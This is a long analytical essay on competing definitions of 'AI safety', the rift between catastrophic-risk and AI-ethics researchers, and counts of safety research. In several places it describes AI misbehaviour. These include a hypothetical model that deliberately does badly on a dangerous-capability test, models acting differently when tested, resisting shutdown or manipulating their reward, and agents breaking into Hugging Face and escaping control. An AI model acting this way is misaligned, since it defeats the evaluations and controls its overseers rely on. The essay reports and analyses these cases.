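Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, regardless of what people now mean by the term.

1. A good definition serves two purposes. It explains why the field's central research programmes belong together, and it helps to reduce harm from AI.
2. The aim of reducing harm unites work that otherwise has little in common, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power and software that detects unusual inputs.
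3. A definition limited to future catastrophes explains less. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and methods such as training on human feedback apply to small harms as well as large ones.
4. A definition limited to the methods of safety engineering also explains less, because it leaves out the philosophical work.
5. A field reduces harm most effectively if it ranks projects, and chooses experts to advise governments, only by how much harm they can prevent. Both narrower definitions automatically push some useful projects and experts down the list.
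6. A definition wider than the Safety Conception would let in projects that do not aim to reduce harm, and it is hard to see what would then unite the field.

They conclude that the Safety Conception is the best definition available.

Someone who prefers the catastrophic definition can reply to the third step that researchers study current models to prepare for future ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that this assumes lessons from current models will carry over. They add that if two papers reported similar experiments, only the one that mentioned future catastrophes would count as safety research, which they call gatekeeping. But their own definition, the Safety Conception, also depends on aims. If one team makes an image classifier more reliable to prevent accidents, and another runs the same experiments to sell a better product, only the first is doing AI safety.

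The fifth step is less informative than it looks, because a field that ranks projects by how much harm they prevent will prevent a lot of harm, provided its estimates are good. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that already exist. A funder could learn within a year whether a project had made a loan model fairer, but might never learn whether another project had made loss of control less likely. A field that ranked everything on one list could therefore favour work on the harms it can measure. A funder could correct for this without a narrower definition by reserving part of its budget for catastrophic risks.

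### Two objections to the wide definition

One objection to the Safety Conception is that it includes everything. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that plenty of work on the ethics of AI has little to do with reducing harm. Their examples are research on who can legitimately hold power, transparency as a value in itself, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and new forms of political representation. Even a tool that explains a rejected loan application, so that the applicant can challenge it, may fall outside the Safety Conception if nobody uses the explanation to prevent future harm.

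Another worry about a wide definition is that research on catastrophes would lose its priority. Some supporters of a wide definition answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more, but their argument does not depend on this.

They also expect readers to object that the dispute is only about words. But their argument is about how to organize research, so it applies to any separate discipline for existential risk, even one not called "AI safety".

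### The case for separate names

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports arguments for a narrow definition from two people who have long worried about human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants one name for keeping AIs from killing everyone and another for getting banks' AIs to make fair loans. He thinks that different problems usually need different thinking, so a broader definition is usually a mistake. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, advises people to name their specific concern, such as deepfakes.

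This is good advice, but it does not determine which project should be called "AI safety". Research on extinction could take a more specific name, such as "extinction-risk research", and leave the general term for everyone to use. Aguirre's version lends some support to this, since "AI safety" is not a precise name for extinction risk. The substantive disagreement with Harding and Kirk-Giannini is over whether the problems are different enough to need separate fields.

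One argument for a narrow definition is that catastrophic risks and other harms from AI are, in some respects, different problems. A bank can test a loan model by comparing its decisions on similar applicants from different groups. Testing whether a model would resist shutdown is harder, because the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to philosophical arguments about superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Those arguments led to research on alignment, on ways to constrain a model's harmful behaviour, and on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Work on fair lending has no obvious counterpart to containing an AI agent.

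The two kinds of problem also overlap a lot. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text in their training data. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. Sycophancy is a form of misalignment that could amplify bias or cause psychological harm without any catastrophe. Interpretability is useful for both kinds of problem too. Whether an algorithm discriminates can depend on how it reaches a decision, so an auditor may need to look inside it, much like a researcher checking for deception.

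Another argument for separate names is that a term becomes less informative as it covers more. After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that "safety" now covered almost every value, according to *Risk of What*. Albergotti compares the wide definition to an imaginary expansion of OSHA, the US agency for workplace safety, to cover discrimination, retraining for laid-off workers and carbon emissions. He argues that no single agency or profession could do all that well. The comparison works better for agencies than for research fields, which can divide into specialisms. Medicine includes surgery and psychiatry, though few people expect one doctor to practise both. Still, if a company using the wide definition says it has 200 safety staff, readers learn very little unless it also says what those staff work on.

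Albergotti adds the political argument that a term covering both content moderation and bioweapons would make all AI safety look partisan, a worry raised by an attendee at a White House advisory panel in March 2024. Consistent with that worry, the British and American governments both removed "safety" from their institutes' names within sixteen months. But both institutes kept their work on weapons risks, so the political association seems to have damaged the name more than the research.

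### Harm that nobody can undo

Extinction deserves special attention because it is irreversible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls harm "catastrophic" if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but humanity could still recover, and "existential" if humanity could never recover. People usually make technology safer by studying what went wrong, but they could not do that after an existential disaster, so prevention has to work the first time.

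Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, puts more trust in gradual learning. To the objection that fixes for present systems won't scale to superintelligence, she replies that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. That history does not answer the argument from irreversibility, because aviation could recover from its crashes. Her proposal for a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation, is a better answer. OpenAI's agents did limited damage when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but researchers learned a lot from it about how agents escape control. Studying small failures may therefore better prepare the field for an irreversible one.

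Irreversibility also supports a narrower definition than the ones narrow frameworks use. Humanity would recover from an attack just large enough to count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53, so the argument, taken strictly, would limit AI safety to existential risks. That would exclude most of the weapons and cyberattack scenarios that developers and legislators track. Irreversibility is a strong reason to prioritize existential risks within AI safety, but a weaker reason to exclude everything else from the term.

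### Psychological harm as a middle position

In *Risk of What*, a January 2025 draft, Laura Fearnley and colleagues approach the question as safety researchers who have to assess risks in practice. They would extend their field's traditional focus on physical harm to include psychological harm, but not systemic harm, meaning damage to whole communities or social structures, such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democracy.

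Supporters of a narrower definition give two reasons to leave out systemic harm. The first is practical. A safety assessment has to identify a risk, analyse its causes and judge whether it is acceptable, but systemic harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so nobody can find them by testing a model's outputs. The second reason is that a discipline responsible for every social problem would become overloaded and vague.

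Fearnley and colleagues think psychological harm is more manageable, and they use social media as a precedent. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological", and Australia banned children under 16 from social media partly because of its effects on mental health. Psychologists also have standard ways to measure distress. To show how an assessment might work, Fearnley and colleagues draw a "bow-tie" diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, such as abusive output from a chatbot. The left side lists causes, such as poor monitoring by the developer, and measures to prevent the event, such as adversarial testing. The right side lists consequences and measures to limit the damage, such as a cap on how long a vulnerable person can use the chatbot.

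They describe a variety of harms. Google's Gemini responded to a user's factual question about households by telling the user to "please die". In 2023, campaigners gave chatbots prompts about extreme thinness, and 23 percent of the answers promoted eating disorders. A less obvious risk comes from Dora, a voice assistant that talks to patients by phone for Britain's National Health Service. If Dora handles all the easy consultations, doctors see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner.

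However, this boundary is hard to maintain. Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which includes even frustration and sadness. They also accept that people probably suffered psychologically when faulty AI systems wrongly accused them of debt or denied them care. By the same reasoning, a biased loan model distresses the people it rejects, so discrimination would count as a safety issue after all because of its effects on individuals. They would answer that a system is unsafe only if the risk of harm is unacceptable, so mild distress need not make it unsafe.

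In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2024) defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. This definition depends heavily on what counts as unacceptable, which Habli argues is a social question in which the people affected should have a say. He took a wider view of harm here than in the 2025 draft he co-wrote. He wanted AI safety to consider everything from social bias to physical accidents, while reserving specialist methods for physical and psychological harm. His 2024 version may be more workable because it limits where engineers apply their methods without narrowing the term itself.

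### Small harms that add up to a catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) questions whether social harms and existential risks are separate. Most discussion of existential risk assumes what she calls the decisive hypothesis, in which one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, ends or permanently cripples civilization. She proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and interact over time until society is so fragile that a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

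She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, mass surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. AI systems also profile people unfairly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Because people no longer trust their governments or one another, they cannot organize a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

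Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. COVID-19 showed that shocks spread fast, but it did not cause a permanent collapse, so it does little to show that recovery would be impossible. Another objection is that nobody could predict or track so many interacting harms. She replies that the real world is complicated, and that the difficulty is a reason to monitor for warning signs. That is sensible, but she leaves the thresholds and simulations to future research, so for now the hypothesis rests on a plausible story, as do many versions of the decisive hypothesis.

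The accumulative hypothesis gives people who limit AI safety to catastrophic risks a reason to care about some social harms, but not all of them. Kasirzadeh says that not every social risk has existential implications, so someone would still have to show that biased lending, for example, weakens society enough to have them. She also accepts that decisive and accumulative risks need different institutions. For decisive risks, she suggests central controls like those on nuclear weapons, and for accumulative risks, a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, as financial regulators do. A law that counts only single incidents, as SB 53 does, would not cover the gradual build-up and would apply, if at all, only to the final shock.

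### A review of 383 papers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to find out what safety researchers study. They searched two databases of academic literature, Web of Science and Scopus, finishing on 1 November 2023. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to include a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word related to a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy".

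The search produced 2,666 papers, and they found 117 more by following citations from 11 influential ones. They then excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear need for safe AI as a motivation, or applied only to one very specific use. That left 383, about one in seven. They sorted the risks into eight types, listed here from most to least common:

1. **Noise and outliers:** a model performs badly on corrupted, mislabelled or unusual data.
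2. **Lack of monitoring:** people cannot see how a model works or whether it violates privacy or other principles.
3. **System misspecification:** designers misunderstand what the system needs to do.
4. **Lack of control enforcement:** an agent's goals differ from what people want.
5. **Unsafe exploration:** an agent does something dangerous while it learns by trial and error.
6. **Adversarial attacks:** someone tampers with a model's inputs or training data.
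7. **Non-stationary distributions:** conditions change after training.
8. **Undesirable behaviour:** an agent modifies itself, manipulates its own reward or resists correction.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is broader than existential risk and continues the work of older fields such as aviation safety. According to Kasirzadeh, roughly two-thirds of the 383 papers they reviewed propose or test a practical way to reduce a risk. The few papers on extinction belong to the smallest group.

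The search terms partly determine this result. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that tolerate errors in data, so a search for it will find many papers about noise and outliers. The requirement that authors mention a need for safe AI removes some of these, but the choice of that word probably still affected the order of the list. The terms also omit "fair", "bias" and "privacy", so the database search would miss a paper on fair credit scoring unless it also used one of the three chosen words. None of the eight types is discrimination. The review therefore supports a wider definition than extinction, but it does not show that the field includes the ten people who reduce bias in hiring advice.

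The choice of databases, by contrast, leads to an undercount of research on catastrophic risk. A lot of this research appears first as preprints or on forums such as LessWrong, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they missed much of it.

A later study, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), used a different definition and got very different results. It used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, assigning each paper one main class. "Safety" covered work on highly capable systems and risks such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Discrimination and privacy went under "ethics", and the robustness of narrow or deployed models under "reliability". Most of the papers on noise and outliers would therefore probably not count as safety research under this definition.

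Only eight of the 2,182 papers in the safety class mention race. This is partly because a paper mainly about racial discrimination would be classed under ethics, and Silva describes the definitions of the classes as the main design decision. The figure still suggests that safety researchers rarely consider race even as a secondary matter.

The review of 383 papers also covers work only up to late 2023. Silva found that safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, which implies that about 1,300 of the 2,182 safety papers came from 2025 alone. The review is good evidence that much peer-reviewed work on "safe" or "robust" AI up to its cut-off dealt with ordinary engineering faults, but it provides little evidence about the field in 2026. No count of papers can establish which definition would be best.

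### Three cases

Suppose a bank's model unfairly rejects applicants from one ethnic group, a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to harm himself, and a new model deliberately does badly on a test of whether it can help build weapons. The table shows whether work to prevent each problem would count as AI safety. The answers are inferences from the definitions.

| Definition | Biased loan model | Chatbot that encourages self-harm | Model that conceals its abilities |
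|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophic-risk boundary | No | No | Yes |
| Catastrophic-risk boundary with accumulative risk | Only if it helps to destabilize society | Only if it helps to destabilize society | Yes |
| Safety engineering | If the work uses engineering methods | If the work uses engineering methods | If the work uses engineering methods |
| Physical and psychological harm | Only if the distress is an unacceptable risk | Yes | Yes, because the hidden ability could lead to physical harm |

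The definitions differ most on the loan model. Yudkowsky uses it as an example of a problem that needs a name other than "AI safety", while *Astra*, the Indian taxonomy that leaves out catastrophic risks, includes digital lending among the uses of AI it examined.

A chatbot that contributes to a user's suicide is the hardest case for the narrow definition. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company denied the allegations. Most people would call such a chatbot unsafe, and even the engineers' traditional definition of safety covers a death. A definition limited to catastrophic risks excludes these deaths because they happen one at a time. Its supporters could follow Aguirre's advice and call the problem "chatbot self-harm", but they would then have to explain why AI safety does not include a product that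 endangers its user's life.

Work on the model that conceals its abilities counts under the Safety Conception, even though the model has not yet hurt anyone, because harm could follow if developers released it without knowing what it can do. That harm need not be catastrophic. A loan model could behave fairly during an audit and discriminate afterwards, and a chatbot could give careful answers to testers and dangerous ones to teenagers. Methods for detecting concealment would help in all three cases, which is some of the best evidence for Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view that the two kinds of research belong in one field.

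## The dispute over who may use the name "AI safety"

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers who study bias and those who study catastrophes to share one field. Since 2023, many of these researchers have instead argued over who may call their work "AI safety". The name helps people get research funding, seats in policy discussions, press attention and public trust.

### What the name brings

Effective altruists generally fund AI safety research, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide to the factions. Their movement began with a focus on global poverty and has increasingly turned to existential risk. Governments also fund this work, as the British institute's budget shows.

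The subject also helps campaigners get access to politicians. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) writes that his campaign group, ControlAI, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year.

Trust is harder to measure, but few people will say they are against safety. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compares the term to "election integrity", which everyone claims to support while meaning different things by it. Companies can also give the label to existing staff. Albergotti reports that Google moved 90 percent of an AI ethics group, the Responsible Innovation Team, into its Trust and Safety team. The ten people who reduce bias in hiring advice could likewise become "safety" staff without changing what they do.

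These examples don't separate the value of the name from the value of the work. A donor who fears extinction would probably pay for research on it under any name. The name matters more to outsiders, such as a minister who wants to consult "AI safety experts" and has to find out who they are.

### Two communities and their texts of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called in a one-sentence statement for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and company heads, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed the statement.

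Replies came quickly, including a *Nature* editorial that June titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article responding to the editorial, quotes its editors as writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists several more replies, including a *Guardian* piece that October in which an expert called doomsday warnings a distraction.

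People on the catastrophic-risk side include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Timnit Gebru is probably the best-known figure on the other side, which is often called AI ethics. She left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on the problems of large language models, and later wrote a *Wired* article titled "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'".

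*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, describes the standing complaint each side has about the other. Ethics researchers object that focusing on unlikely disasters takes talent, money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Engineers object that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" often give them nothing specific to change in a model.

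The two sides also disagree about who used the name first. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people in the AI bias field had scorned extinction risk, and guessed that they were broadening the word to kill efforts to prevent extinction. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that foundational safety work had always used a broad definition, and that the British government was the one trying to narrow it.

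Yudkowsky called his claim a guess and offered no evidence about anyone's motives. Nelson's "always" is too strong, since Axios traces the phrase "AI safety" to researchers who, about a decade earlier, worried about existential risk. But she has a point about the technology companies, because their trust and safety teams were already dealing with abuse and harmful content when few people outside research had heard of AI safety.

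### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

The complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction could mean that it makes the public care less about present harms, or that it takes money and lawmakers' time away from addressing them. Researchers have better evidence about public concern than about money and lawmakers' time.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third, or 10,800 people in total.

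One group of participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then judged statements about each kind of outcome, rating how capable AI was of causing it, how likely it was within ten years and how much it would matter, depending on the experiment.

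The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller, statistically uncertain amount in the third. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

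One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051, with the usual cutoff at 0.05). There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests an occasional chance result is likely, so the failure to repeat this one is a good reason to discount it.

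*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post by someone who takes existential risk seriously, overstates the finding by citing it as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". The participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics have years of coverage in mind. A person can give high ratings to both kinds of risk, but a funder who spends a million pounds on containing AI agents cannot spend it again on fair lending. The participants were members of the public, who don't set research budgets or write bills. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich release, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

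The limited evidence on whether governments' attention to catastrophic risk crowds out present harms is mixed. President Biden signed an executive order in the week of the Bletchley summit, when catastrophic risk had more political attention than ever before. The order covered AI's harms in housing, work and education as well as frontier models. The British institute's move away from bias looks more like crowding out, but ministers might have dropped bias anyway. A proper test would follow budgets over several years to see whether funders cut grants for fairness research when they started paying for research on loss of control.

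Less talk of extinction might not help the ten people much either. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks its committee named included cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation, and biased hiring advice does not obviously fit among them.

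### How rarely the two communities work together

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide from the author names on research papers. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance technology". A language model then removed papers that were not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442.

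The keywords also determined each paper's community. The 2,874 papers with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, the 2,959 with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the 609 with both as mixed. In their instructions to the language model, Roytburg and Miller gave a study of gender bias in hiring algorithms as an example of an ethics paper, so the ten people would belong to ethics.

They then looked at who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. About 83 percent of the links between co-authors joined people in the same category. That is a high figure, but some of the other results make the divide look less complete:

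- **Mixed authors.** Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had used keywords from both lists across their papers. These people may be switching between subjects, or the lists may not separate the subjects well. "Interpretability" is a safety keyword and "AI governance" an ethics one, though researchers in both communities use both.
- **Distance.** Suppose two people are one step apart if they have written a paper together. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of pairs made up of a safety and an ethics researcher are connected, compared with 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.
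- **Go-betweens.** The best-connected 1 percent of authors are on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the communities, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of how fragile the connection is. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53 percent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people write with a great many others.

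The study is fairly good evidence that people in the two communities seldom write papers together, but weaker evidence of hostility between them. Specialists in most fields write mainly with others in their own specialty, and a comparison with two neighbouring subfields that get on well would show whether this gap is unusual. Co-authorship data also don't measure whether the two communities read each other's work, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge.

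### A word that groups share without agreeing on it

Politicians can address both communities with one phrase, even if the two rarely work together. Wang explains this by calling AI safety a "boundary object", a term from the study of science for something that different communities can use together without agreeing on exactly what it is. His example is Biden's order, which covered under the heading of safe AI civil rights, lost jobs, biological security and foreign actors who train large models. A civil rights lawyer and a biosecurity expert could both support the order without agreeing on what made a model safe.

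A loose term like this makes cooperation possible, but it can also hide conflicts between the people who use it. Wang points to American controls on the export of advanced chips, which are mostly about competition with China but can also pass as a safety measure because they limit who can build frontier models. Yet a worse rivalry with China might raise existential risk as well as reduce it, and he thinks that calling the policy "safety" makes this trade-off easy to overlook. He wants people to keep asking whose safety a policy protects. People worried about extinction may find that question irrelevant, since extinction threatens everyone, but it would be the first question for someone who studies welfare systems that cut off poor claimants by mistake.

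In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023), policy director of the New York research institute Data & Society, objects to the term itself, even when it is defined broadly. Vice President Harris had just offered a definition covering both threats to humanity as a whole and threats to individuals and communities. Chen called this smart politics but still advised people who care about present harms to resist the label.

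Chen draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. President Truman's administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and it described their right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this implied lawful violence was acceptable. In her account, reform then came to mean better procedures and more professional police, and it became harder to challenge state violence itself. Chen fears that "safe AI" will similarly lead to audits, standards and reports while companies keep collecting personal data and weakening workers' position.

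The ten people's work illustrates his point. They can make hiring advice treat men and women alike, and a broad definition would count that as safety work. But neither their tests nor the definition covers whether employers should use software to profile applicants at all. On Chen's view, counting their work as AI safety might even make that question harder to raise, because the product would have passed a safety check.

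Chen relies on one historical parallel, and concern for "safety" sometimes leads to more than reporting requirements. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright because the risks are unacceptable. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. However, neither example does much about data collection or the power of employers in general, which were Chen's concerns.

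### The partisan turn

The word "safety" became politically awkward in early 2024, after Google's Gemini produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, apparently because of measures to keep it from drawing only white people. Many conservatives took this as proof that the industry's safeguards were "woke". Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, complained to Albergotti about a "purposeful confusion of terms" between saving civilization and deciding how many women in headscarves should appear in pictures of car mechanics.

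Elon Musk tried to redefine the term "AI safety" instead of attacking it. According to Axios, he led an effort to make it mean removing limits on what a model may say, on the grounds that training a model to avoid offence trains it to lie. Someone who fears censorship more than hate speech can sincerely call that safety, but a content moderator uses the word to mean the opposite.

These attacks were about content moderation, so people concerned with extinction could hope to avoid them by keeping the two subjects separate. That has not worked very well, although the renamed British and American institutes kept their work on weapons. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that by September 2026 President Trump was calling fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Neither statement concerned diversity or misinformation.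 Catastrophic risk had become a partisan issue in its own right, because acting on it would mean slowing down American companies.

Advocates have responded by choosing other words. Anthony Aguirre told Albergotti in 2024 that the world was perhaps at "maximum safety coverage" and that people would soon use other adjectives. Alfour tells campaigners to talk openly about extinction and superintelligence. Others had advised his group to stick to "current issues", but he thinks the results proved them wrong, because 112 British lawmakers supported its campaign. The campaign itself reported that number, and lawmakers risk little by signing a statement. Even so, that support is hard to reconcile with Kasirzadeh's warning that talk of extinction makes practical lawmakers wary of science fiction.

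### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent.

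People had given similar warnings before. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks these spread because the attack on Hugging Face and AI's results in mathematics had already made the public uneasy, and because fear makes a simple story. He observes that the views that reached a mass audience included some of the most extreme views of the risk.

The attention did not necessarily bring trust. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* collected statements from nine current and former AI researchers and executives. It noted that some people who endorsed the warning had the word "safety" in their job descriptions, and asked what had taken them so long. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticised journalists for treating employees of AI companies as the natural authorities. It quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed"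 in the coverage, where critics of the whole framing end up in a box for sceptics.

Gebru again argued that algorithmic bias and disinformation are hurting people now and that a focus on future catastrophes only draws attention away from them, according to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, an Argentine report from September. In a later CNN interview, summarized in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she extended this criticism to talk of national security, saying it can take decisions about AI out of public debate.

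A harsher version of the charge is that companies warn of extinction *in order to* distract people from problems such as plagiarism and water use. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that many of the people who give these warnings don't work for the companies, and that company leaders said the same things before they had companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 percent or more.

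This is a good answer to the theory of a plot, but not to Gebru's complaint about attention, since a sincere warning gets as much news coverage as a cynical one. Sincere people can also be wrong about the danger. Alexander adds that 72 percent of the researchers wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether they were thinking of extinction, bias or both.

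By this time the press mostly applied the name to one side. Texas Public Radio calls people who fear catastrophic outcomes "safetyists" and lists AI ethics as a separate faction. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* sorts people by whether they want to slow AI development or speed it up, which leaves no obvious position for someone who works on biased hiring advice. Psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI is as dangerous as Alexander believes, has tried to separate the word "safety" from extinction. In November, his *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) discussed "the difference between AI safety and AI doom".

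### A big tent or a small one

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks now want a broader movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, describes a protest outside Anthropic's office the month before, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. AI-generated coverage showed a dense crowd around a banner about saving jobs, but the real signs were more obscure, and one wished for the companies' chips to shatter. The article argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. Kasirzadeh similarly wrote in 2025 that a wide view of safety helps to build coalitions because security experts, ethicists and engineers see their own work recognized in it.

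A broad AI safety coalition would also have to include people who reject the idea of superintelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects on society will unfold over decades, as those of electricity did. They cover a wide range of harms without dismissing catastrophe, and they want society to become more resilient to accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment.

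The two sides have less common ground on policy, so they could attend the same conference on AI safety but could hardly campaign together. Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, partly by increasing inequality. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that the world needs an immediate and indefinite moratorium on frontier AI.

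The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also rejects how Narayanan and Kapoor divide up the risks in its reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor give lower priority to risks they call "speculative", and the group denies that anyone can separate out such a category and then neglect it. For people who expect superintelligence within years, a broad coalition that treats risks this way leaves out the one they joined to prevent.

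Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* questions estimates of the chance of doom and says there is little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. But it treats the Hugging Face attack as serious, because software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. People who hold this view and people who fear extinction might therefore still cooperate on better containment of AI agents.

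Politicians have begun to form such alliances without settling what to call them. In September 2026 Sanders, a socialist, joined Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. According to Texas Public Radio, both demanded government oversight, corporate accountability and significant restrictions on AI development, but Sanders wanted a treaty with China to avoid an arms race, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI altogether.

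## Published counts and grades of developers' safety work

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory define safety research differently. The institute, a think tank that counted safety papers from three leading AI companies in 2024, would have left out a paper on methods for reducing bias in hiring advice. The observatory, which estimates how much of the world's AI research concerns safety, would probably have included it.

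### Eighty papers from three companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a think tank paper, counted papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on "safe AI development", which it defined as developing AI systems "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". It set no figure for "large-scale", but the term brings the definition close to covering catastrophic risks only.

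Delaney and colleagues included papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that were relevant to safe AI development and either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there. They judged relevance from the title and abstract, and read further if they were unsure. They put each paper in the one category that fitted it best.

The researchers excluded some work that they thought might also reduce large-scale risks: fixes for systems already in use, technical tools for governance (such as ways to prevent the theft of dangerous models), and improvements to the setting in which AI operates, such as stronger cyber defences. That left a total of 80 papers from the three companies.

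| Research area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
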